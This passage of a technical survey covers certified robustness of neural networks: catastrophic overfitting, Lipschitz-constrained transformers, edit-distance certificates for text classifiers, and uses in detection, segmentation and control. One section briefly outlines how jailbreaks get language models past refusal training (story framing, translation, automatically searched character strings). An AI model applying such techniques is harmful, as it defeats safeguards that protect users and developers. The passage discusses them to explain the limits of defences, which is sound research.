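*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) shows that even a flat adversarial loss can be a misleading sign of robustness. Catastrophic overfitting is the sudden collapse of one-step adversarial training, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues encountered on ImageNet. Pan reproduced it with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using ℓ∞ perturbations of size 8/255, and saved the weights every 100 batches along with a running average of recent weights. Within one 100-batch interval, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under the same attack throughout.

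Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, for 12 pairs saved around the collapse. At each point along the line, Pan reran the one-step attack and measured the training loss, which changed by at most 7.5% along every path. On the six paths from after the collapse, accuracy under the ten-step attack fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. Training therefore had almost no gradient that could push the weights back.

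The loss that stayed flat was the one-step adversarial loss, and it stayed low because the one-step attack had stopped working. After the collapse, robust accuracy measured with a three-step attack of small steps was as high as 86%, a clear sign of gradient masking. To fix this, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under the ten-step attack drops on held-out images. With a stronger one-step method, about half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none collapsed with it. The reset did not fix the plain one-step training in which Pan measured the flat paths, because the running average eventually drifts there too.

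### Which disagreements are real

Some of these results conflict only because the measures of flatness differ. Multiplying the last layer by 50 leaves the network's predictions unchanged. It lowers Walter and colleagues' relative sharpness on correctly classified images but would probably raise the measure that Stutz and colleagues use. On an image that an attack already fools, the loss grows almost in proportion to the scores, and so does its change when the weights move by a fixed fraction of their size. Pan's flat paths do not contradict the 0.85 correlation either, since Stutz and colleagues used a 20-step attack, which would have detected the collapse.

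Dherin and colleagues found that a weight-gradient penalty lowers the average slope of a network's outputs. This is also compatible with the weak carry-over in the 2023 comparison, which measured the curvature of the loss, because a penalty can reduce slope noticeably and curvature only a little.

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) concludes that stability under weight changes brings stability under input changes, and the reverse. Cicek and Soatto's networks, which are equally stable in their inputs but not in their weights, seem to contradict this. Whether the two claims conflict depends on the factor that converts the size of an input change to the size of the corresponding weight change. In Yoo and Yoon's theorem, this factor is the largest singular value of the input Jacobian divided by the smallest singular value of the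 weight Jacobian.

For the linear score with w = (3, 4) at x = (0.1, 0.2), this factor is 5/0.224, or about 22. A loss that stays low for weight changes of up to 0.1 then guarantees a low loss for input changes of up to 0.0045. For w = (300, 400), the guarantee covers input changes of only up to 0.000045. The same flatness gives less protection when the network is steeper in its inputs, so the theorem cannot replace a limit on input sensitivity.

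Opazo's objection to Walter and colleagues holds under any definition of flatness, because their certificate omits a gradient term and is invalid without it. Their experiments with scaled weights and with confidently wrong images remain valid because they do not depend on the certificate.

Researchers also disagree about which weight changes matter. Wu, Xia and Wang argued that robustness needs flatness in the worst direction, not just in random ones. Stutz and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with a correlation of 0.85 for random directions and 0.54 for the worst one. Some of that difference may be noise. Retraining the same baseline network the same way lowered its worst-direction measure by about a fifth, from 6.49 to 5.1.

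## Can transformers and language models be made Lipschitz?

Researchers have built transformers with a finite Lipschitz constant, but none yet supports certificates as strong as those of convolutional networks. Transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent image classifiers, split the input into pieces called tokens, such as short words or patches of an image, and represent each token as a vector. The main obstacle is attention, the layer in which tokens exchange information. Text adds another problem because a sentence, unlike a photograph, cannot change by a tiny amount.

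### Attention with two tokens

Attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. To score a pair of tokens, it multiplies their vectors by learned matrices, takes the dot product of the results, and divides by √d, where d is the dimension of the vectors. The weights are proportional to e^score and add up to 1.

The weights depend on the tokens, so this is not an ordinary linear layer. Suppose there are two tokens, the single numbers x₁ and x₂, and all the learned matrices equal 1. At x₁ = 0, both scores for the first token are 0, so the weights are ½ and ½ and the first token's output is x₂/2. The table shows what happens when x₁ moves from 0 to 0.01.

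| x₂ | Output at x₁ = 0 | Output at x₁ = 0.01 | Output change divided by input change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 5.25 | 25 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 2,311 |

When dot-product self-attention acts on two scalar tokens, x₁ and x₂, that serve as their own queries, keys and values, the output for x₁ always lies between the two tokens. A larger x₂ widens that range and makes the attention weights shift faster as x₁ changes. The output's slope with respect to x₁ is ½ + x₂²/4 at x₁ = 0, so it grows without limit as x₂ increases. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm.

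A finite Lipschitz constant exists if the tokens stay within a bounded region. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports that the known bounds for this case grow with the number of tokens and their size. Kim and colleagues note that the region must be worked out separately for every layer, since it depends on the weights of the layers before it.

### Repairs and what they give up

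Most transformers already limit the size of the tokens with layer normalisation, which subtracts a token's mean from its entries and divides them by their standard deviation. But this can magnify small differences between tokens. For example, the tokens (1.01, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.01) become (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which makes the difference between them a hundred times larger. The magnification is even greater when the entries within each token are closer to equal. Software usually adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With a common choice of 10⁻⁵, the magnification cannot exceed about 316 per layer, which is still far too large for a certificate.

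*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaces layer normalisation with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. CenterNorm has a Lipschitz constant of almost exactly 1 for long vectors, but it does not fix the size of the tokens, so the other layers have to keep them from growing.

Kim and colleagues changed the attention score to minus the squared distance between the transformed tokens. In the two-token example, a distant token then gets almost no weight, and the slope never exceeds about 1.3. This requires using the same learned matrix on both sides of the comparison, which slightly reduced accuracy in their tests. The Lipschitz bound grows with the number of tokens N, roughly as log N in ℓ∞ and √N · log N in ℓ2. With one head (one set of learned matrices), single-number tokens and every matrix norm equal to 1, the ℓ2 bound is about 115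 for 100 tokens and 590 for 1,000.

In tests on predicting the next character of English text, standard attention failed to train beyond 10 layers at a fixed learning rate, while the distance-based version trained stably with 18, the most that fitted on the graphics card. Their best test losses were 1.017 and 1.008 respectively. Dividing the distance-based layer by its Lipschitz bound, so that it shrinks every difference between inputs, raised the two-layer loss from 1.168 to 1.246, but extra depth made up for most of this, with a loss of 1.029 at 16 layers.

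LipsFormer instead rescales the transformed tokens to length 1, which turns the score into a cosine similarity that doesn't depend on the lengths of the token vectors. The rescaling divides by the vector's length, so it needs its own small constant ε, and the bound contains the factor 1/√ε as well as a term that grows with N². *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) points out that the published LipsFormer code sets ε to 0, which may leave it with no bound.

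A smaller change, which Newhouse and colleagues took from earlier work, is to divide the scores by d instead of √d. The usual √d suits vectors that point in random directions, because their dot product is typically about √d, but the dot product of two aligned vectors can reach d. For d = 256, the new scores are 16 times smaller. With suitable scaling, attention is then 1-Lipschitz as long as the tokens have a root-mean-square (RMS) size of at most 1. The guarantee weakens for larger tokens.

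Transformers also have residual connections, which can double the difference between two inputs at every block. LipsFormer multiplies the block's output by a learned weight that starts at 0.1 or 0.2. With a weight of 0.1, 24 such blocks have a combined bound of about 10, compared with 17 million for ordinary residual connections. Newhouse and colleagues average each block's input and output, as Parseval networks do. Both changes limit how much one block can alter its input.

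Qi and colleagues made these changes to stabilise training. On ImageNet, their smallest model reached 83.5% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for the CSwin transformer it was based on, and it did not need the usual warm-up at low learning rates. Training failed when they put back standard attention or layer normalisation. But they constrained the weights only at the start of training, so the trained network has no guaranteed small Lipschitz bound, and they report no certificates.

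### Training with an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues maintained the bound throughout training by capping the norm of every weight matrix after each step. In 2,400 training runs on small networks, Muon, a recent optimiser, gave both lower losses and lower Lipschitz bounds than the more common AdamW. Muon gives every weight update the same spectral norm, equal to the learning rate η, so an update can increase a matrix's norm by at most η. Weight decay of strength λ reduces a norm of w by ληw at each step. This cancels the largest possible increase when w reaches 1/λ, so the norm can never exceed that value. AdamW does not limit the norm in this way.

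A small transformer with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's text with a Lipschitz bound below 2, reached 60% accuracy and a loss of 1.29. A published baseline had a loss of 1.47, but it may not have been carefully tuned.

The larger test used a model with 145 million parameters and general internet text. Accuracy is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly, and the last column gives the largest number that appeared inside the network on a batch of 393,000 tokens.

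| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
| Matrix norms capped at 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Matrix norms capped at 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Matrix norms capped at 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

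Matching the ordinary transformer required four times as much training text and a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴. A bound can get this large because a feed-forward block with two matrices of norm 16 may magnify a difference up to 227 times, and the bound for attention rises as the token vectors grow. The true constant is probably far smaller, since the activations stayed below 200. But a certificate has to use the bound, and a radius divided by 10²⁶⁴ is too small to change any number the computer stores.

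The caps did make training more stable. The capped versions trained without layer normalisation, whereas the same architecture diverged without the caps. Newhouse and colleagues tested resistance to attacks only on a small image classifier. A network with a Lipschitz bound of 15 withstood larger changes to its input than one with a bound of 7,619, although both were 45% accurate on unaltered images.

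Results for attention in certified image classification have been negative. *CertViT* (2023) reports that simply forcing a low Lipschitz constant on transformers with distance-based attention leaves both clean and certified accuracy very low. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) tested Lipschitz transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and none beat convolutional residual networks of the same configuration. Brau and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

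The most successful designs therefore leave out attention. *LipShiFT* (2025) instead shifts some channels to neighbouring positions, and LipNeXt uses a similar method to reach billions of parameters. Randomised smoothing can still be used with transformers.

A related method, PixelDP, adds noise inside the network and needs a Lipschitz bound only on the layers before the noise. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) shows that Gaussian noise behaved as the theory predicts when added after the first layer, which turns image patches into tokens. When the noise was added after an attention block, the network learned to absorb it, so accuracy did not fall at any noise level and the method certified nothing.

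### Small changes to a text

A language model looks up a vector for each token in a table, so its first layer receives continuous inputs. A certificate in that vector space can still cover no text other than the original. This happens when the certified radius around a token's vector is smaller than the distance to the nearest other token's vector, because a typed prompt can only produce vectors that are in the table.

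Comparing texts position by position also works poorly when their lengths differ. Adding "A" to the front of "great film" shifts every later character, so almost every position appears to have changed. The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, instead counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. The distance between "great film" and "A great film" is two, because the "A" and the space after it are each one insertion.

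*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) computes a Lipschitz constant with respect to Levenshtein distance, also called edit distance. Edit distance applies only to characters, but the inner layers of a network produce sequences of vectors. The paper's method, LipsLev, therefore uses an extension called the ERP distance, in which inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the total, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them.

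1. The table of character vectors has a constant equal to the greatest length of any vector or the greatest distance between two of them, whichever is larger. This is the most that one edit can change the first sequence.
2. A convolution of width 10 uses each character in ten neighbouring outputs, with a different slice of the kernel each time. Its constant is the sum of the slices' norms.
3. The network adds up the outputs over all positions, and the last layer's constant for two classes is the distance between their rows of weights.
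4. The product of these constants, G, limits how much one edit can reduce the gap between the two scores. Dividing the gap by G and rounding down gives the number of edits that cannot change the answer. A gap of 2.6 and G = 1.2 certify two edits.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues divided each layer by its Lipschitz constant during training, which keeps G at or below 1. The table shows their results on four datasets. For each dataset, it uses the vector norm that certified the most texts at one edit. "Attacked" is the share of texts that a strong attack failed to break. The Fake-News figures come from only 50 articles.

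| Dataset | Clean accuracy | One edit: attacked | One edit: certified | Two edits: attacked | Two edits: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 62.2% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 69.7% | 45.3% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

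When only one edit is allowed, a computer can check the certificates by trying every possible change, up to 85,686 per text on AG-News. This gave a true robust accuracy of 62.1% on AG-News, so LipsLev failed to certify more than a third of the robust texts. But LipsLev took only about a hundredth of a second per text, compared with 29 seconds for trying every change. An older method that propagates ranges of values through the network certified 61.5% of reviews on IMDB, almost twice as many as LipsLev, but took over two minutes per review and could not handle two edits.

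The constraint lowers accuracy considerably. On held-out SST-2 sentences, a network without it classified 87.2% correctly and had no certified answers, while the constrained version classified 66.6% correctly and had certified answers for 7.2%. Adding G to the loss as a penalty did not work better. With the strongest penalty, 34.1% had certified answers, but only because the classifier gave almost every sentence the same answer. Giving every sentence the same answer would be correct 55.7% of the time.

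These networks have one convolutional layer and read single characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list three obstacles to doing the same for a transformer. First, its tokeniser groups characters into tokens, and one typing error can change the grouping, so the tokeniser needs its own Lipschitz constant. Second, transformers that read single characters do poorly on tasks such as IMDB. Third, the existing ways to make attention Lipschitz limit how much its output changes when its input vectors change, and this limit does not easily translate into one for edits to the text.

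*CERT-ED* (2024) instead uses randomised smoothing to certify robustness to edits within a given edit distance. It deletes each token at random with a fixed probability, classifies what is left, and takes a vote over many such copies. Suppose two texts of the same length differ in r tokens, and each token is deleted with probability 0.9. If the same positions are deleted from both texts, the remaining copies are identical with probability at least 0.9^r, so the vote share of any class can differ by at most 1 − 0.9^r. If the top two classes have 90% and 10% of the vote, replacing up to four tokens cannot change the predicted class. As with Gaussian smoothing, the classifier can be a transformer.

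### Paraphrases and jailbreaks

Certificates for one or two edits cover little beyond typing errors. Edit distance also doesn't reflect similarity in meaning. A good model should treat "Do not reply" and "Do now reply" differently, though they are one edit apart, and should treat two polite ways of asking the same question alike, though they can be dozens of edits apart.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. An attacker may wrap the request in a story, translate it, or add a string of odd characters found by automatic search, as Andy Zou and colleagues did in 2023. The attacker does not have to stay within a few edits of the original request, so a certificate around that request does not cover the prompt the model receives. A larger radius would not solve this, because it would also include many harmless requests that should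 get a different answer.

One could measure distance by meaning, for example by comparing another network's internal representations of the inputs. The certificate would then be only as reliable as that network, which an attacker could also try to fool.

A language model's output is also harder to certify than a classifier's single choice. A model that writes 200 tokens makes 200 choices, each with its own margin, and a certificate for the whole reply is no stronger than the certificate for the choice with the smallest margin. The weight-gradient penalty used in fine-tuning does not solve this, because it concerns changes to the weights, not to the prompt.

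### Detection, segmentation and control

The bound is more clearly useful where inputs are continuous measurements and small errors in them matter. An object detector outputs the coordinates of a box around each object, and attacks on the image can shift the box or make it collapse. If the coordinates have a known Lipschitz constant, the bound limits how far a given change to the image can move the box, and no margin is needed. The detector reports an object only if its score passes a threshold, so for detection the distance from the score to the threshold takes the place of the margin.

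Image segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so each pixel has its own margin. If the map from the image to all the pixels' scores is 1-Lipschitz, the size of an input change also limits how many pixels can change class. Changing the class of one pixel with a margin of 0.2 takes an input change of length at least 0.14, and changing 100 such pixels takes at least 1.4. Brau and colleagues highlight medical images as a use for such networks, because one certificate can limit how much of an outlined region may be wrong.

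In control, the input is the state of a machine, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train one Lipschitz network as the controller and another as a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like measure of distance from the target state. If V keeps falling whenever the state is outside a small region around the target, the system ends up near the target and stays there.

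V has to fall even when a disturbance, such as wind, pushes in the worst direction. The worst push raises V at a rate equal to the size of the disturbance times the length of V's gradient along the directions in which the disturbance can act, the same calculation that links adversarial attacks to gradient penalties. Wei and colleagues check the condition by dividing the possible states into boxes. They compute how fast V changes at the centre of each box and bound how much that rate can vary within the box. If V falls at a rate of 0.5 at the centre and the rate changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, V falls everywhere within 0.125 of the centre. If that region does not cover the whole box, they split the box and try again. Knowing each layer's norm also lets them bound V's second and third derivatives, so they can use larger boxes and finish sooner.

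A small Lipschitz constant doesn't hinder the Lyapunov function V, because V remains valid when multiplied by any positive number. It can hinder the controller, which may need to react sharply, so Wei and colleagues allow the controller a larger constant. They verified the method on six simulated systems, including a pole balanced on a cart, a quadrotor moving in a plane and a robot arm.
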